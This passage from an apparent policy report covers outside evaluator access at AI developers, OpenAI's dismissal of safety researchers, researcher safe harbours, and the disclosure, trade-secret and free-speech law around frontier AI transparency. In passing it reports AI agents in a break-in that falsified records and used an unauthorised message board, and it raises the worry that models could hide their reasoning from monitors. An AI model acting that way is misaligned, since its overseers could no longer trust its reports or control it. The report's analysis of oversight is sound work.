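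The drawbacks of a ban on working for rivals depend on whether it covers people or whole organisations. A ban covering organisations would have affected METR immediately, since it had six people inside Anthropic in October and signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. If five developers each wanted two evaluators, such a ban would require ten organisations, far more than the few that do this work now. A ban covering only individuals would let METR send separate teams but would keep them from comparing notes. If Halden and Osier had the same flaw in their monitoring, the teams might not realise that the problem was common to the industry.

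#### Withholding the most valuable secrets

A developer can also give reviewers access to most of its systems but withhold a few kinds of information. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team has company computers, an office and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network).

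Keeping a model's architecture secret protects information that rivals would want, but some safety claims depend on that architecture. Developers monitor agents partly by reading the models' written reasoning. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. METR could perhaps discover this from tests or conversations, but checking the design would be easier.

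Anthropic plans three tiers of access for reviewers and has put METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access. Limiting access at first makes sense when a company doesn't know a reviewer, but it also gives the reviewer a reason not to offend the company.

OpenAI's November agreements give its four assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. thezvi welcomes this but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

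Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive facts to only some reviewers, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise files that the reviewers never see. The reviewers would then have to trust the AI system, which is a problem if the developer under review built it.

### What employees can tell a reviewer

Test records rarely include tests that a manager rejected, so a reviewer has to learn about them from staff. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with employees, Reuters reported. In a private interview, an engineer can criticise a manager's decision without the manager present.

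Companies set different terms for reviewers. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

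Suppose one of three engineers on a team tells Apollo that they stopped a test early to meet a deadline, and no document mentions it. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a claim that may rest on a misunderstanding. But Apollo's request for confirmation would reveal to managers that someone had talked, and with only three engineers on the team, they might guess who.

#### The OpenAI dismissals

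Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

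KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the accounts the other two gave on X. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

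OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing of three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

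The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has published no specific evidence against the researchers, and they can't prove what its managers were thinking. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still give them something he shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but in November it signed METR as an assessor.

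The dismissals may make other employees cautious, whatever the reason for them. Someone who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, and may tell evaluators as little as possible. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi treats the request as an early test of the company's sincerity.

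The law offers little protection to employees who speak frankly to outside reviewers. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act's access clauses entitle reviewers to speak to staff but don't protect staff who answer frankly. Congress could forbid retaliation for truthful answers to an auditor or IVO. Developers might object that this would excuse careless disclosure, but the reviewer would already have a duty of confidentiality.

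### Researchers whom no developer invited

Academics, journalists and hobbyists can test only what a company sells to the public, and they do so at some risk. Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which are part of a good safety test. The artist Reid Southen found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts.

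In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Southen and other researchers proposed two kinds of safe harbour, meaning protection for people who follow certain rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people over good-faith research if they report flaws responsibly. Under a technical one, it would not close their accounts for such research. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for both careful auditors and good-faith safety research.

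The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. If Halden sees 5,000 questions about nerve agents from one account, it can't easily tell whether they come from a university chemist or a terrorist. Halden could ask researchers to register first, but it could then give them a safer version of the product. Goyal and colleagues' cheating experiment suggests that people who see only the outputs would struggle to notice the swap. A better arrangement would let researchers test anonymously and appeal to an independent body if the company bans them. Halden could still block a suspicious account during the appeal.

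American authorities have given researchers only partial legal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on generative AI from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles to this research came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

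Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act's sections on reporting and review contain a safe harbour for uninvited researchers. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs covers only licensed reviewers. The U.S. House bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' incident reports but could choose whether to read anyone else's.

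## What has to be published

Few people will ever question a frontier developer's staff or read its test records. Customers, journalists and most legislators have to rely on what the company publishes. Halden, the hypothetical developer whose new model gave help with biological weapons in 40 of 200 test conversations, could share four kinds of information:

- Its safety framework contains the promise to run such a test before each release.
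- A summary of the results gives the outcome, perhaps in one line: the model helped in 20% of test conversations.
- The full results contain all 200 conversations, the grades that staff gave them and the exact conditions of the test.
- An incident report tells officials that something has gone wrong, such as the theft of the model's weights.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish the framework and the summary. Incident reports go to officials in confidence, and no developer has to publish its full test results. The FRONTIER Act would largely keep this arrangement.

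### Who publishes what, and when

The table below compares California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois statute and the July text of the federal bill. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The New York column shows the rewritten act, which Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, three months after she signed the original, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

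| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, published | Large developers, since January 1, 2026 | Large developers, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, from January 1, 2028 | Large developers, from one year after enactment |
| Basic facts about a model, published by its release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
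| Risk assessments and their results, published by release | Summaries; large developers | Summaries; large developers | Machine-readable summaries; large developers | "Information relating to" them, machine-readable; all frontier developers |
| Full test results | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Risks from internal use, in confidence | Large developers, normally every three months | Large developers, normally every three months | Large developers, normally every three months | Large developers, normally every three months |
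| Critical safety incidents, in confidence | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| First yearly government report on incidents, without names | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also report the extent to which they used outside evaluators and what else they did to follow their frameworks.

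All four texts let a developer publish its report when it releases the model. Customers can read the report on the first day, but outsiders get no chance to object before the release.

A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model. In the three states, the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. If Halden retrains its model a little every month and treats each update as minor, the model could become much more capable within a year without a new report. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the criteria instead.

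The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework duty until 2028 but set no separate start date for the transparency report, so the reporting duty begins with the rest of the law in January 2027. During 2027, a developer will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires one.

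#### Two gaps in the federal text

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require every frontier developer to report assessments made under "the frontier AI framework at issue". Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller developer could leave that part of its report empty.

The bill also defines "assessment" as a review by a licensed IVO. Under a literal reading, a transparency report would have to cover only IVO reviews, not the developer's own tests. The drafters can hardly have meant this, because companies that would never have an IVO must also publish reports. A court would probably read the word in its ordinary sense, but the sponsors should fix the definition because the developer's own tests are the main content of these reports.

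#### Confidential releases

Some developers give a powerful model to a few customers first. Under the state laws, giving a model to any third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Halden let a bank use a hacking model to check the bank's software, Halden would have to publish a report, even if no one else knew the model existed.

The federal bill would let Halden delay publishing its report if it released the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. Halden would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the day of the release, and publish it once it deployed the model without those obligations. The delay would help protect the bank from attackers who want to know what the model can do. But the bill sets no time limit, so a developer could keep the public uninformed for years if it does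 not release the model more widely.

### Models that only staff use

None of the four texts requires a transparency report until a model is deployed, so the internal research model that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack would not have needed one.

The three state laws require a company's framework to describe how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send officials a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, so if Halden made no assessment in a given quarter, it could argue that it had nothing to send. The federal wording is tighter, because it calls for "a summary of an assessment" at least every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. Officials in New York and Illinois must also agree to any slower schedule, while California lets the developer choose any reasonable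 schedule and notify the state.

The laws don't specify what these summaries should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories: what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who oversees it. They intend the list for public system cards as well as confidential reports, and weigh the risks of disclosure in each category. A summary of test scores alone would not distinguish a model that answers staff questions from the same model running thousands of experiments overnight with no one watching, although officials would worry more about the second use.

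### Incidents that officials would hear about

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly, limiting it to four kinds of event. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

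The Hugging Face break-in, one of the most alarming AI incidents so far, might not have been reportable under SB 53's definitions. The loss-of-control clause wouldn't apply, because nobody is known to have been injured. The deception clause might, because some agents falsified records. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation measured hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either side.

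The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control would count. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 23. The government could argue for an earlier deadline because staff had seen agents using an unauthorised message board on June 27. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and using a message board may not qualify.

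When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all four texts require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public would normally learn about incidents only from the yearly government reports, which leave out names and anything that would expose trade secrets. If there are only five large companies, readers will easily guess which company was involved in an incident that has been in the news, but they will have more trouble learning about incidents that the news didn't cover.

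### False and misleading statements

The state laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in advertisements and interviews.

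A false statement doesn't break the state rules if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold. If Halden tested a model thoroughly, wrote that the model couldn't design a pathogen, and was proved wrong by a university team a year later, it wouldn't have broken the rules. If Halden had sincerely made the same statement after a ten-minute test, it would have acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

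The federal rule covers only statements that a developer "knowingly" makes in a transparency report. It includes the same good-faith exception, which adds little because a company that knowingly writes something false will rarely be acting in good faith. But the federal rule is broader in that it applies to every subject the report must cover, and the statement doesn't have to be material.

| What Halden does | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
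|---|---|---|
| Its chief executive, who knows about the 40 conversations, says in an interview that the model poses no biological risk | Probably a violation | Not covered, because it isn't in a transparency report |
| Its report gives 2% instead of 20% because nobody checked a typing error | Probably a violation, because publishing an unchecked figure is hard to defend as reasonable | No violation, because Halden didn't know |
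| Its report gives 20% and leaves out a tougher test in which the model helped in 70% of conversations | Probably a violation | Probably a violation, because the report knowingly conveys a false impression |
| Its report lists a language that staff know the model can't handle | Not covered, because it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk | Violation |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for the smallest company that the state laws treat as large, which has $500 million in revenue. The penalties in New York's act apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could break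 the act's rule against false statements without risking a fine under it. Neither California nor New York lets private citizens sue over these violations.

### What a bare score hides

Under any of these laws, a developer can report a test in one sentence. Britain's AI Security Institute found that one model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version did so in 6 of 10. If the developer copied only those two scores into its transparency report, a reader might conclude that the success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%.

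Ten attempts can't establish that. If p is the model's true success rate, the chance of exactly k successes in ten independent attempts is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95% interval contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, about 7%. Its upper end is the rate at which a model would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. The same calculation for 6 successes gives 26% to 88%.

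The two intervals overlap a lot. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the later version would still get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. The later version may well be better, but these attempts are weak evidence for it. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 attempts each, the intervals would narrow to 21–40% and 50–70%, and the improvement would be hard to doubt.

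The uncertainty matters less for some decisions. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company deciding whether to restrict the model could therefore reasonably act on three successes without waiting for another 90 attempts.

Better statistics would still leave out much of what a reader needs:

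- **Number of tasks.** A hundred attempts on one network show how reliably the model beats that network. It might fail every time on another one, or on one with people defending it.
- **Effort.** A low score is not reassuring if the testers made little effort to draw out the ability, as with Halden's 20%.
- **Human baseline.** The score means one thing if an expert would need 20 minutes for the same attack and something else if it would take 20 hours.
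- **Safeguards.** Readers need to know whether the testers had switched off the model's filters.

### A reporting standard, and what the law takes from it

Researchers have already described most of what a good report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with model examples. They developed it because existing reports often lacked the information outsiders need to judge a test's quality. The six categories also fit the network attack well, although the criteria don't cover hacking.

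| STREAM category | What it could add to "3 in 10" | Nearest duty in the four texts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which real attacks the simulation resembles | Framework must describe the thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| Construction and grading of the test | Number of networks; what counts as completing the attack | None |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Tools, computing budget, safeguards on or off | None |
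| Performance of the model | Number of attempts and range of uncertainty | Results, but not the uncertainty |
| Baseline | How human experts do on the same network | None |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind | Partly covered by the duty to report steps taken under the framework |

SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute doesn't set a standard for reporting a test. It only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices. A large developer could comply by writing that its model completed a simulated network attack in 30% of attempts and that this rate was below its threshold.

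Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require summaries in a machine-readable format. This would make it easy to collect every developer's scores in one spreadsheet, but a score of 30% on Halden's network might not be comparable to 30% on another company's. A more promising clause in the federal bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for the reports. That might be enough to require STREAM's items, though a developer could argue that the power to set a format doesn't include the power to require new facts. Congress could avoid this argument by naming the most important items in the bill, starting with the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

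*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with STREAM, points out that some developers already give many of these details to government institutes. It argues that wider publication would let more experts find weaknesses in the tests. Details of biological tests can also help people with bad intentions, but knowing the number of questions or the width of an interval does not help anyone make a pathogen.

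### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 required little that the leading developers weren't already doing, and it lets them use their system cards as transparency reports. The main change in 2026 was that frameworks and reports became compulsory and developers could be fined for false ones.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. They call the law a critical first step but say more work is needed, including a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. In their view, California also still has to decide how detailed a framework should be. Until it does, officials will find it hard to prove that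 a vague framework breaks the law. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, so the group has knowledge of both the companies and the state, and ties to both.

The public can't yet judge the law's confidential reporting requirements. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027.

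The strongest enforcement step of the year relied on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet. The case suggests that a state doesn't need a special AI law to challenge misleading statements about safety, although published frameworks and reports give its lawyers more statements to compare with the facts.

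Two days later, California released recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The state evidently doesn't consider disclosure sufficient.

### Whether mandatory reports become formulaic

Critics expect lawyers to turn compulsory reports into boilerplate. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety requires demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. That description fits the framework, but it fits the transparency report less well, because the report must summarise results.

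Experience with another California law gives the critics some support. AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026, requires developers to describe the data they use to train generative AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures. OpenAI described its data in general terms in a short document and disclosed that it also uses synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models. Readers would have learned little from the companies' disclosures about what was in the training data.

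Supporters can answer that even dull documents allow comparisons. Anyone who saves each version of a framework can check whether a company weakened it without announcing the change. *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure this across frontier developers. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's modest scope but says the law's real test is how valuable the reported information is. AB 2013 suggests that developers will publish only a general description if that is all a law requires. It would be much harder for them to be vague about how many attempts they made, because they would have to give a figure.

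#### Reasons not to look

A more serious objection is that reporting duties give developers another reason to test lightly. Suppose Halden has run the test that gave 20% and is considering the tougher one, which would cost $200,000. If it runs the tougher test and gets 70%, publishing only the 20% would mislead people, but if it skips the tougher test, it can truthfully report 20% and claim good faith. The false-statement rules penalise a company that hides a known danger much more heavily than one that chose not to find out.

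A large developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, so Halden has another reason to keep its framework vague.

A second reply is that the state laws require a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. A court could decide that Halden had no reasonable basis for calling its model safe when it had tested the model only by asking for help in plain words. That argument would be weaker if Halden had published only the figure and made no claim about safety. It would fail under the FRONTIER Act, which would penalise only knowing falsehoods.

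Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by requiring developers to report how thoroughly they tested. Halden would then have to publish that its staff spent two days on the test and never disguised a request. Readers could see that 20% was a low estimate, and Halden would gain much less from avoiding the tougher test.

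## When a test result is a trade secret

A developer that must publish its test results may object that some of them are trade secrets. If they are, the US Constitution may require the government to compensate the developer for the disclosure. But the legal definition of a trade secret excludes much of what a company would like to keep private.

### The legal definition

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue people who steal or misuse their secrets. Nearly every state also has a law based on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model text for state legislatures from 1979. Under both, information is a trade secret if it meets four conditions:

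- **Type.** The federal act covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including methods and compilations. Almost anything in a test report qualifies.
- **Secrecy.** People who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering, such as buying a product and taking it apart.
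- **Value from secrecy.** The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because those people don't know it.
- **Reasonable measures.** The owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as restricting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements.

The value condition excludes a lot of embarrassing information, because bad news is a trade secret only if someone else could make money from it. Some bad news can meet this condition. The official comment on the uniform act gives the example of long and expensive research which proves that a process will not work, because a competitor who read it could avoid trying the same process.

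New York never adopted the uniform act. Its courts rely on a 1939 definition of a trade secret, which generally covers things a business uses continuously and excludes information about single events. Under New York's own law, Halden, the hypothetical developer, could probably claim its standard method of testing models as a trade secret, but perhaps not the result of one test.

### Five things a developer might withhold

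American courts have rarely had to apply this definition to AI test reports, so the answers below are predictions. Suppose Halden wants to leave five things out of its report on biological weapons.

#### The risk score

Halden's model gave dangerous help in 20% of test conversations. Only Halden's staff know the figure, but knowing it wouldn't help its rival Osier build a better model. Halden might lose customers if the figure were published. But in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court wrote that a company hasn't lost a trade secret when published data reveal its product's harmful side effects and sales fall. A trade secret's value lies in the edge it gives over competitors. Anyone with access to a released model can also run a similar test, so a bare score for such a model is probably not a trade secret.

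An unreleased model is a harder case because competitors can't test it themselves. If Osier learned that Halden had an internal model that could break into most corporate networks, Osier might bring forward its own release. Halden would also have a reasonable claim to secrecy if the report showed that a filter it had spent eight months building didn't lower the score, since Osier could then skip the same work.

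#### The test questions

Halden has a strong trade secret claim to its private test questions. If biologists spent a year and $2 million writing 500 of them, Osier could save most of that time and money by copying them. It could also train its model to refuse those 500 questions and get an excellent score without making the model any safer.

Halden has no such claim to questions from a public test. If an outside evaluator wrote the questions and kept them private, the secret normally belongs to the evaluator. The number of questions and their general subject would rarely be secrets, because knowing them saves a rival almost no work.

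#### The method for drawing out an ability

The more determined testers got help in 70% of conversations by disguising their requests and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. Whether their method is a trade secret depends on how much detail the report gives. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies can more easily claim trade secret protection for "nuts and bolts" information, which lets a competitor replicate their work, than for general descriptions. Osier would learn very little from "Testers spent three weeks disguising their requests as vaccine research", but the exact prompts and software could save it three weeks of work. The software could also improve Osier's products, because software that helps an agent succeed in a hacking test may help it finish a customer's programming job.

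Courts could disagree about whether a method that combines published tricks is a trade secret. A combination of known parts can be one, but Halden would have to show that the combination itself was valuable and not generally known. Terrorists could also use the exact prompts. That is a good reason to withhold them even if every rival already has them, but it is a security reason rather than a trade secret claim.

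#### Training details that explain a score

Suppose Halden's next model scores 2% because staff used a new technique to remove dangerous virology papers from its training data. The technique is probably a trade secret, but the fact that Halden filtered its data probably isn't, because many developers filter theirs.

A high score can also be misleading, for example because the model was trained on the test questions. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief to a federal court in which a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal this problem, called benchmark contamination. Osier gains nothing from learning that Halden's test was contaminated, so Halden could hardly call that fact a trade secret. But outsiders might need a full list of Halden's datasets to discover the contamination, and that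 list could well be a trade secret.

#### Data on research speed

Halden's records might show that AI agents had cut the time for a typical experiment from ten days to four. Osier could use that figure to decide whether to try the approach or how many agents to run. Halden has a fairly strong trade secret claim if it keeps the figure confidential, but loses that claim if its chief executive discloses the figure at a conference. Courts would find it harder to decide whether a rough statement is a trade secret. From "research is about twice as fast as last year", for example, Osier would learn that something works but not how. The revised FRONTIER Act could make this dispute important, because its sponsor wants to require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors.

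### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Publishing a trade secret destroys this property because its value depends on secrecy.

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data, which it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. It sued over the agency's power to publish the data and to use them when reviewing rivals' applications. The Supreme Court considered whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected each study to stay secret. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted it, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

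| Monsanto submitted the data | The law at that time | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Did not address publication | No, because nobody had promised secrecy and the industry had long attracted regulation |
| From then until September 30, 1978 | EPA could not publish data that a company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, because Monsanto had relied on an explicit promise |
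| After September 30, 1978 | EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data even if they were trade secrets | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit |

Publishing a study could therefore be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it in 1975, but not if it had submitted it in 1980. The Court treated the later submission as a bargain in which Monsanto gave up secrecy in exchange for permission to sell in the United States. Monsanto could keep a study secret by selling the product only abroad. Even for studies submitted in the middle period, Monsanto could only seek compensation and could not stop the agency from publishing.

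#### Cigarettes and drug prices

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New England, reached a different result in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* in 2002. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and its health department could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and federal law let them submit one combined list that didn't name brands.

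The court struck down the publication rules, although Massachusetts argued that the companies knew the terms, as Monsanto had after 1978. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella reasoned that the state offered no special benefit in return for the recipes, only the right to keep selling a lawful product. He also considered the health benefit too speculative to justify destroying their value.

Drug makers made a similar argument and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires manufacturers to report on large price increases. The state posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. According to the manufacturers' trade group, PhRMA, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. Oregon had not published any of them, but PhRMA argued that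 the state would have to pay each time it did.

The Ninth Circuit weighed three factors courts apply to regulations that reduce the value of property: the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact, and the character of the government's action. Manufacturers knew when they filed that Oregon might publish what they submitted. If it published only part of a compilation, the rest might keep much of its value. The judges also saw permission to sell in a heavily regulated market as a benefit comparable to the one Monsanto received.

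PhRMA challenged the whole law, so it had to show that no publication could ever be lawful. A manufacturer could still sue over a particular disclosure, though PhRMA (2026) contends in its Supreme Court petition that the ruling leaves companies with no takings claim at all. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

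Frontier developers are in much the same position as the tobacco companies, because the AI disclosure laws offer them nothing in return except the right to keep selling a lawful product. But the test results they would have to publish are closer to Monsanto's safety data than to a cigarette recipe. Hattingh argues that AI developers could not reasonably have expected such a new industry to stay unregulated. Developers can answer that American software companies have rarely had to publish how their products work. Unless the Supreme Court settles the matter, a law that would survive a legal challenge in California might not survive one in Massachusetts.

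### How a legislature can avoid a taking

The pesticide, tobacco and drug cases suggest several ways to write a safer disclosure law:

- **Announce the rule first.** A law is easier to defend if it covers only information that companies create or submit after they know the terms. California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in 2026 but also covers models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could strengthen a takings claim.
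- **Be careful with promises.** Suppose Halden sends California a confidential report in 2026, and in 2028 the legislature votes to publish every report it has received. Halden's report would be in the same position as Monsanto's 1975 study. The state could avoid the problem by publishing only reports that developers file after the vote.
- **Publish results and leave out recipes.** The 1978 pesticide law opened up safety data but kept manufacturing processes secret. An AI law could require the score, the number of attempts and the hours of effort, but not the prompts.
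- **Let developers redact trade secrets.** This removes most of the constitutional risk, but gives developers a chance to redact too much.
- **Give something in return.** A licence to release a frontier model would be a benefit like Monsanto's registration, but Congress would first have to create a licensing system.
- **Pay.** The Constitution forbids only uncompensated takings. The pesticide law made companies pay rivals for the use of some of their data, and Congress could similarly let Osier use Halden's test questions for a fee.

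### Compelled speech

A company can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts use three tests, and whether a law survives depends heavily on which one applies.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The duty reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
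| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, including political opinions | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is very hard to show |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but hadn't mentioned that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those costs in such ads, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about its service.

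The Ninth Circuit set a limit on that leniency in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges held that such reports made a company take positions on contested political subjects, so they applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed. They suggested that the state could instead ask whether a company moderated certain categories of content, without making it define them.

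Courts may still strike down a reporting law even if it keeps the reports confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court applied strict scrutiny to a duty to send the state confidential reports on whether online services exposed children to harmful material.

Halden's statement that its model helped in 40 of 200 conversations is a fact about its product. The explanation in its framework of how much risk of mass death the company will tolerate is closer to an opinion, and Halden could cite *X Corp.* against a duty to publish it. California could answer that the framework describes the company's own procedures, and that hardly anyone defends helping terrorists as a political position. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit upheld a duty to explain the reasons for price increases, though Judge Carlos Bea dissented on that point.

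The majority also considered it less intrusive for a state to collect reports and post them itself than to make companies address the public. SB 53 requires developers to publish on their own websites, so a law that had them send the same results to an agency for publication might be easier to defend.

#### xAI's suit over training data

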